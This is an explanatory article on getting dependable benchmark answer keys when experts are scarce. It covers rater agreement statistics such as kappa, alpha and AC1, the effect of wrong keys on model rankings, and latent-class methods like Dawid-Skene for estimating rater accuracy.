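# Establishing Reliable Evaluation Labels When Qualified Experts Are Extremely Scarce

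## What an evaluation label is, and why a shortage of experts makes it hard to trust

Evaluators test an AI system by giving it questions or cases, comparing its output with answers they take to be correct, and reporting the share that match. A test published for others to reuse is called a benchmark. Companies use benchmark scores to choose models and researchers use them to track progress, so errors in the answers used for marking can mislead both.

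Answers to school arithmetic problems are easy to check, but answers about an obscure insect, a dead language or a new theorem are not, because only a handful of people may be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and they are often too busy or too specialised to check each other. Researchers in statistics, psychology, medicine and AI have developed ways to get dependable answers under these conditions. Some methods get more out of the few available experts, and others try to do part of the work without them.

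### Labels, keys and ground truth

Springtails, tiny wingless animals that live mostly in soil, are a good example. The International Union for Conservation of Nature's *Supporting youth in solving the taxonomic impediment* reports about 250 species in the UK, as many as the country has breeding bird species, and its writer can count the UK's springtail specialists on one hand.

Suppose a team wants to test whether an AI system can identify springtail species from photographs. Each *item* is a photograph with the question "which species is this?" A specialist looks at the photograph and writes down a name, which is a *label*. A *rater* is any person or model that assigns labels, so the specialist is a rater. The *answer key* is the set of labels the team treats as correct when it scores the system. The *ground truth* is the species each animal actually belongs to. The team intends the answer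 key to match the ground truth, but some of the labels in it will be wrong.

*Reliability* is how consistently items get the same labels when the same raters, or different ones, judge them again. *Validity* is how closely the labels match the ground truth. A specialist who gives a photograph the same name in March and in October is reliable, but if the name is wrong, the label is invalid. Two specialists who learned from the same faulty guidebook may agree on a wrong name. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that several raters make on the same item for the same reason.

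*Species identification by experts and non-experts* (Austen, Bindemann and colleagues, 2016) shows that experts' judgments can be more reliable than non-experts' without being more valid. Participants saw pairs of bumblebee pictures from field guides and judged whether the two bees belonged to the same species. Experts were more consistent when they saw the same pictures again, and more cautious about committing to an answer, but they were no more accurate. Both groups scored below 60% on a question where guessing does fairly well. Field-guide pictures are a poor substitute for specimens, so that figure shouldn't be taken as the experts' accuracy at work, but anyone who had judged them by their consistency alone would have trusted them too much.

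Teams that collect labels routinely measure agreement between raters instead of accuracy. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which combines a literature review with interviews, describes agreement as the main quality measure in use. Agreement is easy to calculate, and most items have no known ground truth to check labels against. Very few interviewees had even checked whether a rater gives the same item the same label twice.

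One option is to define the truth as whatever a panel of experts agrees on. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) does this for a benchmark of news reporting, but acknowledges that expert consensus is not objective truth and that another panel of equally qualified people might have set different targets.

### Three kinds of scarcity

"There aren't enough experts" can mean several things, and a remedy for one shortage is often useless against another.

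In some fields, there are almost no qualified experts. *The Silent Extinction of Species and Taxonomists* reports that Hungary, despite its long tradition of taxonomy (the science of naming and classifying organisms), has no expert for 42.7% of its 35,650 recorded animal species and only one or two, often retired, for another 33.7%. A team labelling these species cannot convene a panel or take a majority vote, because there is at most one other expert to consult and no third to break a tie. A bigger budget won't help much, since nobody can train a new specialist in time for the next model release. The team can ask the same expert twice, which tests only reliability, or look for evidence that does not depend on that expert's judgement.

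In other fields, qualified people are fairly numerous, but it is hard to get enough of their time. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark of insurance claims, hired four claims experts to check its answer key independently. They worked in pairs without seeing the key, and each pair covered about 5% of the benchmark. The pay was equivalent to 35 days of the experts' regular wages. Cheaper arrangements tend to lose raters. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026), a pilot that asked practising experts to review legal scenarios, planned on three raters per scenario, but so many dropped out that three of the ten scenarios had none.

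Research mathematics now has a severe shortage of qualified reviewers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on open problems, and DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that output on this scale must exceed the human attention available. Their essay is a polemic, but a rough calculation supports the worry. The third batch of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, needed thirty experts to review five systems on ten problems, or at most fifty submissions (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). At that ratio, 722 manuscripts would need more than 400 referees.

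When experts have little time, a project can't have several of them label every item, hold long discussions, or repeat the expert review whenever a new model appears. It can still spend money and use the available expert hours on a well-chosen sample.

The remaining kind of scarcity is within specialties, and it is easy to overlook because the total number of experts can look healthy. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) had thirty referees for ten problems, which ranged from computability theory to von Neumann algebras. Confirming three referees per problem took several rounds of invitations, from lists that the problems' authors had suggested. An expert on metric geometry may be unable to assess work on stochastic differential equations, so in practice the thirty referees were ten pools of three. Only one referee, also suggested by the problem's author,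 checked each author's own solution.

Even the expertise needed for a single item can be split among several people. Jonathan Mattingly, who contributed a problem with two colleagues, wrote that the proof required the right mix of people, because some had the main idea and others knew how to prove the estimates it needed.

Methods that compare raters across a common set of items can't be used when expertise is this finely split. Nobody can calculate agreement between two people who never judged the same item, or rank them by accuracy on questions that only one of them understands. Recruiting more experts helps only if they can judge the same items as the existing experts.

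### Who counts as an expert

Somebody has to decide whose labels to accept. First Proof relied on nomination by people in the field, and the human rights pilot asked for two years of legal study or equivalent practice. *Xpertbench* (2026), which ByteDance released in April 2026, has one of the more elaborate procedures. It contains 1,346 professional tasks in areas such as finance, law, healthcare and education, and contributors had to get past several gates:

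- Everyone needed at least three years of practical experience. The pool held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences, and about 61% of contributors had ties to leading Chinese universities.
- Each candidate sat a proficiency examination in their own domain.
- Each then completed a trial task under the same instructions as the real work. At least one senior annotator reviewed it and could send it back or reject it.

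ByteDance also dropped people whose later work was weak or inconsistent. These checks keep out impostors and careless workers and teach everyone the same standard, but they do not establish that a given expert is right about a given item. The examination covers a domain, and an item may come from a part of it that the candidate has never worked on. The trial task is graded against the senior annotator's opinion, so passing it shows that the candidate agrees with the senior annotator. That agreement is evidence of validity only if the senior annotator is right.

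Credentials are also a weak guide. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops with 123 experts in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do, then answered factual questions from their own area. They agreed closely about who the best experts were, in some groups after introductions of about a minute, and the people they rated highly tended to have more years of experience. But the ratings were poor predictors of accuracy. Across the workshops, the correlation between a person's standing and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, where a negative number means that better-regarded people came closer to the truth. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

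The groups behind that result had 13 to 25 members and answered five to ten questions each, so only a strong relationship could have reached significance. After discussion, five of the six correlations did lean in favour of the better-regarded experts. "Weak guide" seems a fair reading. Burgman has since gone further, saying in Pursuit's *harnessing the power of experts* that only past performance on similar questions shows whether someone can judge an unknown fact, and that experience, publications and status do not.

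A licence may also certify a rater for a different job from the one they are doing. Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, interviewed members of teams that collect labels from doctors. In a glaucoma project, clinicians had to rate a patient's risk from one picture of the retina. In a clinic, they would also have had the patient's age, family history, eye pressure and earlier visits. In a pathology project, the raters were trained clinicians, but their training had not prepared them for one of the questions. Half read it one way and half the other, which made at least half of the data useless.

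So Burgman's advice to look at the track record is probably the best available. Teams usually follow it by mixing in *known-answer items*, whose correct labels they have already established, and checking how each rater does on them. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level specialists working without assistance got only 60.8% of such items right. But someone has to establish the answers first, and in a field with two specialists it is not obvious who would.

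### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose that a fraction *r* of the keys in a benchmark are wrong. Let *a* be the system's accuracy on the sound items, and *m* the rate at which it happens to match a wrong key. The score that the evaluators observe is then

observed score = *a*(1 − *r*) + *r* × *m*

If 20% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a system that answers 90% of the sound items correctly and matches a wrong key 2% of the time will score 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.724, which makes a very good system look mediocre. Even a perfect system, which would never match a wrong key, could only score 0.80, and people would go on believing that models had another 20 points to gain.

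The size of *m* depends on the answer format. It should be tiny when the answer is a long number and much larger when there are only two options. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide data for a rough estimate on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions of which they could certify only 668 without changes. On items whose question or answer they later corrected, seven models had matched the original key 8% to 20% of the time, and the same models scored 43% to 52% after the corrections. The first range somewhat overstates *m*, because some of those items had a faulty question but a sound key.

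If wrong keys fall at random and *m* is the same for every system, they shrink the gaps between systems without changing the order, but neither condition is safe to assume. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for items on which stronger models were less likely to match the key, which suggests that the key is wrong. One reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with the suspect labels 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. It may have seen the test data in training, or its makers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark; we can't tell which from the responses alone. If 20% of keys are wrong, the formula gives a score of 0.796 to a system with 90% true accuracy and the ordinary *m* of 0.38. A system with 85% true accuracy and an *m* of 0.78 scores 0.836, so it ranks higher despite being less accurate.

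Label errors concentrated in the hardest items can reverse a ranking even when no system's answer ever matches an incorrect label. For example, a test might have 70 easy items and 30 hard ones, and System A might do slightly worse than System B on the easy items but much better on the hard ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on 70 easy items | 66 | 70 |
| Correct on 30 hard items | 24 | 15 |
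| True score | 90 | 85 |
| Score with 20 wrong keys spread evenly | 72 | 68 |
| Score with all 20 wrong keys among the hard items | 74 | 75 |

In the last row, wrong keys spoil two thirds of the items on which A is better, so the comparison depends mostly on the easy ones. There is good reason to expect this pattern, because hard items are the ones that the fewest people can check. Benchmark builders also like to keep questions that current models fail, and a question with a wrong key easily passes that filter because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

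Flawed test items have measurable but usually modest effects on model rankings. *BenchMarker* (2026) tested ten models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and found that leaving out badly written questions moved models by up to two places. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), which covers the engineering of heat shields for hypersonic vehicles, compares a cleaner and a noisier version of one test. Every listed model scored 1.58 to 6.58 points lower on the noisier version, and the order changed. After corrections to Humanity's Last Exam, the overall order of the seven models held, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the corrected items alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first.

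### The circle

The shortage of experts also makes it hard to check the answer keys. Land and Bikel used an *LLM judge*, a large language model that acts as a rater, to confirm which suspect labels were wrong. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they skipped this check and counted the keys as correct, because experts had written the questions and judging them was difficult without domain expertise. Zhai and colleagues had teams of experts but still left 689 questions undecided, tagging each with the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

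Even that specialist's labels may be unreliable. In *HERA* (2026), a study of an AI agent that runs measurements on quantum devices, two experts graded the agent's claims and disagreed on 51 of the 145 items that both had graded. They also disagreed about which items could be graded. The second expert called 51 items unverifiable, including 32 that the first had marked correct. Their notes explain some of the disagreement. One expert marked the agent down for poor data before looking at its reasoning, while the other graded the reasoning and noted the caveat that the agent should have given.

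Neither approach is plainly mistaken. Choosing between them requires *adjudication*, in which someone examines the reasons and evidence behind each label instead of counting votes. The adjudicator would have to know quantum devices about as well as the first two do, and we would have just as much reason to check this third opinion.

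## Measuring agreement among two to five experts

The two experts who graded the quantum agent's claims gave the same label to 94 of the 145, a *percent agreement* of 65%. This is the simplest measure of reliability, but it includes items on which raters agree by chance. Two people who toss coins to choose between "correct" and "incorrect" will match about half the time. If each of them instead says "correct" nine times in ten without looking at the items, they will match about 82% of the time. Statisticians have therefore devised coefficients that subtract the agreement expected by chance. These coefficients differ in how they calculate chance agreement and in the kinds of labels and numbers of raters they suit.

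### Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

*Cohen's kappa* is for two raters who sort the same items into categories. If *P*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree and *P*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance,

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Multiplying the two raters' frequencies for each label and adding up the products gives *P*ₑ. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when the raters' labels are close on an ordered scale.

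*Fleiss' kappa* uses the same formula for larger groups, but *P*ₒ is the average share of rater pairs that agree on an item. If two experts say "correct" and a third says "incorrect", one of the three pairs agrees. *P*ₑ is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all raters' labels.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the items at random. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) traces alpha to content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Alpha works for almost any kind of label because the analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two labels. For species names, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numbers, it is usually the squared difference.

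The choice of distance can change alpha greatly. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, had four pathologists assess 50 breast cancer biopsies. On a ten-level measure of cell growth, all four chose the same level for only 10% of the biopsies. Alpha was 0.20 when the levels were treated as unrelated names and 0.81 when they were treated as an ordered scale, because the pathologists' answers were usually close.

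Alpha also handles missing ratings better, which matters because scarce experts rarely label everything. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of ratings for every item, so analysts must discard incomplete items, whereas alpha can use any item with at least two ratings. In simulations by Zapf and colleagues with half of the ratings missing, Fleiss' kappa was about 25% too low, and its confidence intervals contained the true value in only 13% to 41% of runs instead of the intended 95%. Alpha stayed within 1% of the true value. But the simulations removed ratings at random, while real experts tend to skip the items they find hardest, and no coefficient can recover the disagreements they would have had on those items.

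For scores, such as marks out of 100, the usual measure is the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or random error. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) lists six versions, and it is important to know which one a study used because some measure only consistency. With those versions, two experts can have a perfect ICC even if one always marks ten points below the other, which would be a serious problem on a test with a pass mark.

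Versions also differ in whether they measure the reliability of one rater's score or of the average of several. If a single rating has reliability ρ, the average of *k* ratings has reliability *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), so if single ratings have a reliability of 0.57, the average of three has a reliability of 0.80. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of human and AI grading, reports similar figures, with an alpha of 0.571 for one annotator's grades and an ICC of 0.802 for the panel averages. However, averaging reduces only the errors that differ from rater to rater, not the errors that raters share.

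| Measure | Kind of label | Raters | Missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | Two, or an average over pairs | Skip items that only one rater labelled |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories (ordered ones with weights) | Exactly two | Drop the item |
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories | Two or more, same number per item | Drop the item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any | Two or more | Keep items with at least two ratings |
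| ICC | Scores | Two or more | Possible with a suitable version |

### How 92% agreement can mean 0.84 or 0.29

Suppose experts A and B both check the same two batches of 100 benchmark answers. About half of the answers are good in the balanced batch, and nearly all are good in the lopsided one. The experts agree on 92 answers in each batch.

| | Balanced batch | Lopsided batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "correct" | 46 | 90 |
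| Both say "incorrect" | 46 | 2 |
| Only A says "correct" | 4 | 4 |
| Only B says "correct" | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

In the balanced batch, each expert says "correct" 50 times, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is (0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.84. In the lopsided batch, each says "correct" 94 times, so chance agreement rises to 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887 and kappa falls to (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. Kappa is so low because agreement in this batch can exceed chance by at most 0.113, and the eight disagreements take away 0.08 of that.

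If one rater gives every item the same label, observed agreement equals chance agreement and kappa is 0, no matter how often the other rater agrees. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about harms from AI, even though raw agreement was high.

Many statisticians call this a paradox and blame kappa. The best-known replacement is *AC1*, by the statistician Kilem Gwet, which has the same form as kappa but a different term for chance. For *K* possible labels, where π is the overall frequency of each one, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives it as

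*P*ₑ = [sum of π(1 − π) over all labels] / (*K* − 1)

With two labels, AC1's estimate of chance agreement never exceeds 0.5, and it shrinks as one label becomes more dominant. For the lopsided batch, the estimate is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, which makes AC1 0.91.

That looks more sensible than 0.29, but AC1 can also mislead, because it can be high when raters agree only by chance. Two raters who never look at the items and say "correct" at random 94% of the time would agree on 88.7% of items and have an AC1 of 0.87. Their kappa would be 0, which better describes raters who ignore the items. Zapf and colleagues report Krippendorff's argument that the supposed paradoxes come from misunderstanding what observed and expected agreement mean.

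The low kappa is informative here. When expert A calls an answer in the lopsided batch incorrect, B agrees only two times out of six. These two experts therefore do not reliably find bad answers, which "92% agreement" hides. The 92% is the more relevant number if the purpose of the review is to confirm that most answers are fine. It is best to publish the table of counts, as *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* (Quinn, Tryposkiadis and colleagues, 2023) recommends, because readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they like.

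*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that generates engineering problems from 150 templates, shows the same effect with real experts. Three experts in each of five branches of engineering approved or rejected their branch's 30 templates. In the first round, the electrical engineers had 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.365, while the mechanical engineers had only 80% agreement but a kappa of 0.627. AC1 was higher for the electrical engineers (0.926) than for the mechanical engineers (0.792). Only 5 of the electrical engineers' 90 decisions were rejections.

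The civil and industrial engineers approved every genuine template, so kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero) and AC1 is a perfect 1. Unanimous approval could mean that the templates were sound or that nobody read them carefully. To check for careless reading, Gull and colleagues had hidden four templates with deliberate errors in each branch's set, and all fifteen experts rejected all four of theirs. These rejections are better evidence of careful reading than any of the coefficients, although a planted wrong number may be easier to spot than a natural fault.

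### Small samples and fixed cut-offs

A hundred items is more than many expert studies have. Quinn and colleagues reviewed 79 studies of agreement in medical imaging and found a median of 47 patients and four observers, and the studies seldom justified these numbers. In samples this small, changing a few labels can change a coefficient substantially. If A and B had each changed one label in the lopsided batch, so that they agreed on four bad answers instead of two, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54.

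A confidence interval shows how uncertain the coefficient is. One good way to compute it is the *bootstrap*, which draws a new sample of the same size from the items, allowing repeats, and recalculates the coefficient. After a thousand repetitions, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The pathologists in the biopsy study agreed on 96% of cases for one two-way classification, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88, but the bootstrap interval ran from 0.65 to 1.00. The standard textbook formula gave 0.76 to 0.99, but Zapf and colleagues advise against it because its intervals were usually too narrow in their simulations.

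*Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) had three annotators code newspaper articles in pairs, with 40 articles per pair. One pair had a kappa of 0.47, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.73, which is compatible with anything from agreement barely above chance to quite good agreement. Another pair had a kappa of 0.90. A project with only two annotators could have reported either figure, depending on whom it hired and which articles they got.

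The bootstrap resamples the items but keeps the raters fixed, so its interval describes how well these particular experts would agree on more items of the same kind. Other experts might agree more or less. Two raters provide almost no evidence about how much other experts would agree, however many items they label. Some researchers prefer not to report a coefficient. *Dementia service readiness in Pakistan*, with only 36 judgements to compare, omits kappa on the grounds that it would be more misleading than informative.

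Many researchers instead take the coefficient at face value and grade it on a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977, which labels anything above 0.6 "substantial". Quinn and colleagues point out that Landis and Koch themselves described the bands as arbitrary. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes a stricter scale by McHugh that labels 0.60 to 0.79 only "moderate", partly because an agreement rate of 61% would be alarming in a clinical laboratory.

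But the same kappa can correspond to different agreement rates, depending on how common each label is. When two labels are equally common, a kappa of 0.61 means that the raters agree on about 80% of items. When the labels are split 94 to 6, it means they agree on about 96%. A single cut-off therefore sets quite different standards for different tests, and describing it in different words doesn't change that. Two of the imaging studies had 90% agreement, but kappa was 0.84 in one and −0.05 in the other. Applying the Landis and Koch bands to AC1 makes even less sense because AC1 is on a different scale, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns.

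A more defensible approach is to judge agreement by how the labels will be used. If a benchmark must distinguish two models whose scores differ by three points, experts who disagree on 8% of the items may be too unreliable, whatever their kappa. The same experts could be adequate for distinguishing a model that scores 40% from one that scores 80%.

### When there is only one expert

All of these measures need at least two ratings per item, but both can come from the same person. The evaluators wait until the expert has probably forgotten the items, then mix some of them into a new batch in a different order, with the earlier labels hidden. They compare the two sets of labels using the same coefficients. If the gap is too short, the expert may remember the earlier answer, which inflates the agreement. After a long gap, the expert may have learned something, so a changed label could be an improvement.

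The number of repeats matters as much as it does with two experts. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* had three readers interpret the same scans of hip and knee implants twice, and used a published table to set its sample size. Testing against a kappa of 0.50 with 90% power required 59 scans. A lone specialist would have to read 59 items a second time, without adding any new items to the benchmark.

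Repeat labelling can show that an expert is making mistakes. Suppose each item has one right answer and the expert changes 8 of 100 labels on the second pass. At least one of the two labels on each of those 8 items must be wrong, so at least 8 of the 200 labels are wrong and average accuracy is at most 96%. It could be much lower, because consistent labels can still be wrong, as with the bumblebee experts.

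Knowing which items the expert labels inconsistently is probably more useful than knowing the overall rate of self-agreement, because the team can direct any outside help it gets to those items.

### Engineers and eye doctors

EngTrace's main expert study combined repeat labelling with a comparison between experts. Five language models each answered 60 problems, and three experts from the relevant branch labelled each of the 300 responses without knowing which model had written it. They judged every step of the working, every intermediate quantity the solution should reach, and the final answer. Later, each expert relabelled seven responses blind.

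Fleiss' kappa was 0.781 on steps, 0.880 on intermediate quantities and 0.966 on final answers. Agreement was highest on final answers, as one would expect, because experts can compare a final answer with a worked solution, but to judge a step they must decide whether an unusual move is an error or another valid route. When experts relabelled their own responses, Cohen's kappa between the two passes was 0.828.

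That is only slightly above the 0.781 agreement between different experts on steps. The comparison is rough, because the coefficients differ and the repeats covered a small sample, but it suggests that a fair part of the disagreement between experts comes from slips and borderline cases that the same person might decide differently on another day. Using more experts per item, or checking each item a second time, would reduce these errors. The problems were exam-style with computable answers, so the figures are probably near the highest that experts can achieve, and agreement is likely to be lower in fields without worked solutions.

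The kappas in a Polish study of eye disease look somewhat lower but respectable. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* (2022), Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues asked three consultants to grade photographs of 670 eyes on a five-point scale for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. All three were experienced retina specialists, but Poland had no national screening programme and none had much practice grading from photographs. Their kappas were 0.52, 0.78 and 0.61.

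These figures compare each specialist with the final grade, not with the other specialists. The final grade was the one that at least two of the three had chosen or, for the 28 eyes that received three different grades, the consensus they reached through discussion. Each specialist was therefore compared with a standard that included his or her own vote.

This inflates the result considerably. If three people toss coins to decide between "disease" and "no disease", any two of them agree half the time, so the kappa between them is 0. But each agrees with the majority of the three 75% of the time, because a person is outvoted only when both of the others disagree with them. Each person therefore has a kappa of 0.5 against the majority label.

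Grzybowski and colleagues also calculated kappa between each pair of specialists and averaged each specialist's results. These averages ran from 0.31 to 0.40, about half the headline figures, and are the appropriate comparison for EngTrace's 0.781. *Variability in Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Retinal Photography* (Teoh, Wong and colleagues, 2023) used a similar majority standard in Singapore. The retina specialists' agreement with that standard was good to very good, while their agreement with each other was 0.628 on AC2, the version of Gwet's coefficient for ordered scales.

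Label frequency also matters in the Polish data. The three specialists agreed unanimously on 385 eyes, but nearly all of those were healthy. Of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild, the specialists had been unanimous about only two. These grades are therefore fairly reliable for scoring an AI system on healthy eyes, but much less so on the cases screening is meant to find.

### What agreement leaves open

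Raters can agree closely and still make the same mistakes. Before the engineering experts saw EngTrace's templates, Gull and colleagues had three LLM judges screen them. After some revisions, the judges agreed at an AC1 of 0.93 on which templates needed human review, and 147 of the 150 passed. A majority of the human experts then rejected 15 of those 147. A template could pass only if at least two judges had not flagged it, so if the experts were right, at least two judges missed the problem in each of the 15.

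Human experts can make the same mistakes as each other. James notes that people with similar backgrounds may agree closely and amplify each other's biases. Statistical models can estimate each rater's accuracy from patterns of agreement, but only with further assumptions about how raters make mistakes.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, because it may come from an unclear question as well as from grader error. In the Polish study, four patients received a different grade from each specialist and another from commercial screening software. Two of them had scars from earlier laser treatment, and the graders were unsure how to apply the scale to such patients, who would not normally be in a screening programme. A clearer rule would probably have removed most of that disagreement. The other two had several visible lesions, yet at least one grader had recorded no disease. Grzybowski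 and colleagues found no good explanation for this other than human fallibility. All four patients lower kappa in the same way, and settling the correct grades required adjudication.

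## Estimating each rater's accuracy without an answer key

Agreement coefficients measure how often raters match, but not which of them is right. With three or more raters and some assumptions about how they make mistakes, statisticians can estimate each rater's accuracy without knowing the correct labels. They use *latent-class models*, which assume that every item has a hidden ("latent") true label and that each rater reports it with some probability of error. If raters are better than chance and make their mistakes independently, two raters who agree are usually both right, so a rater who agrees with the others more often is probably more accurate.

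### Three raters and two labels

Suppose three experts mark the same benchmark answers "correct" or "incorrect". Let their accuracies be *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, and assume that each expert is equally accurate on good and bad answers and that their mistakes are independent. Experts 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their expected agreement rate is

*q*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

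If *c*₁₂ is twice the agreement rate minus one, this simplifies to

*c*₁₂ = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1)

and the other two pairs have equations of the same form. Multiplying *c*₁₂ by *c*₁₃ and dividing by *c*₂₃ cancels everything about experts 2 and 3 and leaves (2*a*₁ − 1)². Therefore

*a*₁ = (1 + √(*c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃)) / 2

For example, experts 1 and 2 might agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three values of *c* are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and expert 1's accuracy is (1 + √0.64) / 2 = 0.9. The matching formulas give 0.8 for expert 2 and 0.7 for expert 3.

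The negative square root fits the data equally well and gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, because three people who are usually wrong can agree as often as three who are usually right. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) derives the same formula for crowd workers' error rates and rules out this second solution by assuming that every worker is right more than half the time. This assumption is usually safe for experts, but not on trick questions that most of them get wrong.

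They also show how to calculate confidence intervals, which are wide. With 100 items and the accuracies above, the standard error of expert 1's estimate is about 0.08, so a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.75 to above 1. Testing the expert on 100 items with known answers would give a standard error of 0.03. To match that without a key, all three experts would have to label nearly 700 items, which is a lot to ask of people with little time.

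### The Dawid–Skene model

The formula above allows only two labels and gives each rater a single accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, presented a more general model that is still widely used. In their example, five anaesthetists worked from a standard form to rate each of 45 patients' pre-surgery health on a four-point scale. One of them rated every form three times, several weeks apart. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) reuses this example.

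The model estimates how common each true label is, its *prevalence*, and a *confusion matrix* for each rater. A confusion matrix has a row for each true label, with the probability that the rater gives each possible label to items of that kind. A lenient expert who accepts nearly all good answers and half of the bad ones would have this matrix:

| True label | Expert says "correct" | Expert says "incorrect" |
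|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Incorrect | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Anyone who knew the true labels could fill in these matrices by counting, and anyone who knew the matrices could work out the probable label of each item. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM) starts with neither and alternates between the two calculations:

1. For each item, set the probability of each true label to the share of raters who chose it.
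2. In the maximisation step, estimate the prevalences and confusion matrices from those probabilities. An item with a 0.7 probability of being correct counts as seven tenths of a correct item and three tenths of an incorrect one. The entry for true label *k* and given label *l* is the total weight of *k* among items the rater labelled *l*, divided by the total weight of *k* among all the items that rater labelled.
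3. In the expectation step, recalculate every item's probabilities. For each possible true label, multiply its prevalence by the probability that each rater would give the label they actually gave, then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The expectation step can assign a higher probability to the minority's verdict than to the majority's. Suppose 70% of answers are correct. Two experts with the lenient matrix above accept an answer, but a third, who accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 95% of incorrect ones, rejects it. The product for "correct" is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.032, and for "incorrect" it is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.071. The probability that the answer is incorrect is 0.071 / (0.032 + 0.071), or about 69%.

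EM can settle on a solution that is better than its near neighbours but not the best overall, as Joglekar and colleagues point out, so Dawid and Skene's description of it as "slow but sure" is a little generous. It also has the mirror-image problem. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the model to LLM judges, chooses whichever of the two mirror-image solutions agrees better with the majority vote, so the majority still decides which way round the labels go.

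Accuracy is harder to estimate for small expert panels. With four labels, each confusion matrix has 12 free numbers, so the anaesthetists' 315 ratings had to support 63 estimates (60 for the five matrices and three for the prevalences). In the published version of the same article, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) note that EM often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 on such data, which would mean that an expert never makes a particular mistake. They prefer a Bayesian version that starts from a mild assumption about accuracy, equivalent to roughly eight earlier ratings per true label, 60% of them correct. Its estimates are more believable, but if a label applies to only four items in the test, the assumption will outweigh the evidence.

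Raters must also judge many of the same items. *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts' Decision Quality* (Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva, 2021) covers cases without this overlap, such as doctors who each see only their own patients. Its method learns from each expert's past decisions and a small number of verified cases. It needs a long record of similar decisions, which a hospital may have but the builders of a new benchmark usually won't.

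### Raters who share mistakes

All of this assumes that the experts make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that, of the three experts with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, experts 1 and 2 learned from the same faulty guidebook, which makes both of them wrong on one item in ten. Expert 3 never read it. On the remaining items, all three behave as before.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
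| True accuracy before the shared mistakes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Estimate | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| True accuracy with the shared mistakes | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Estimate | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

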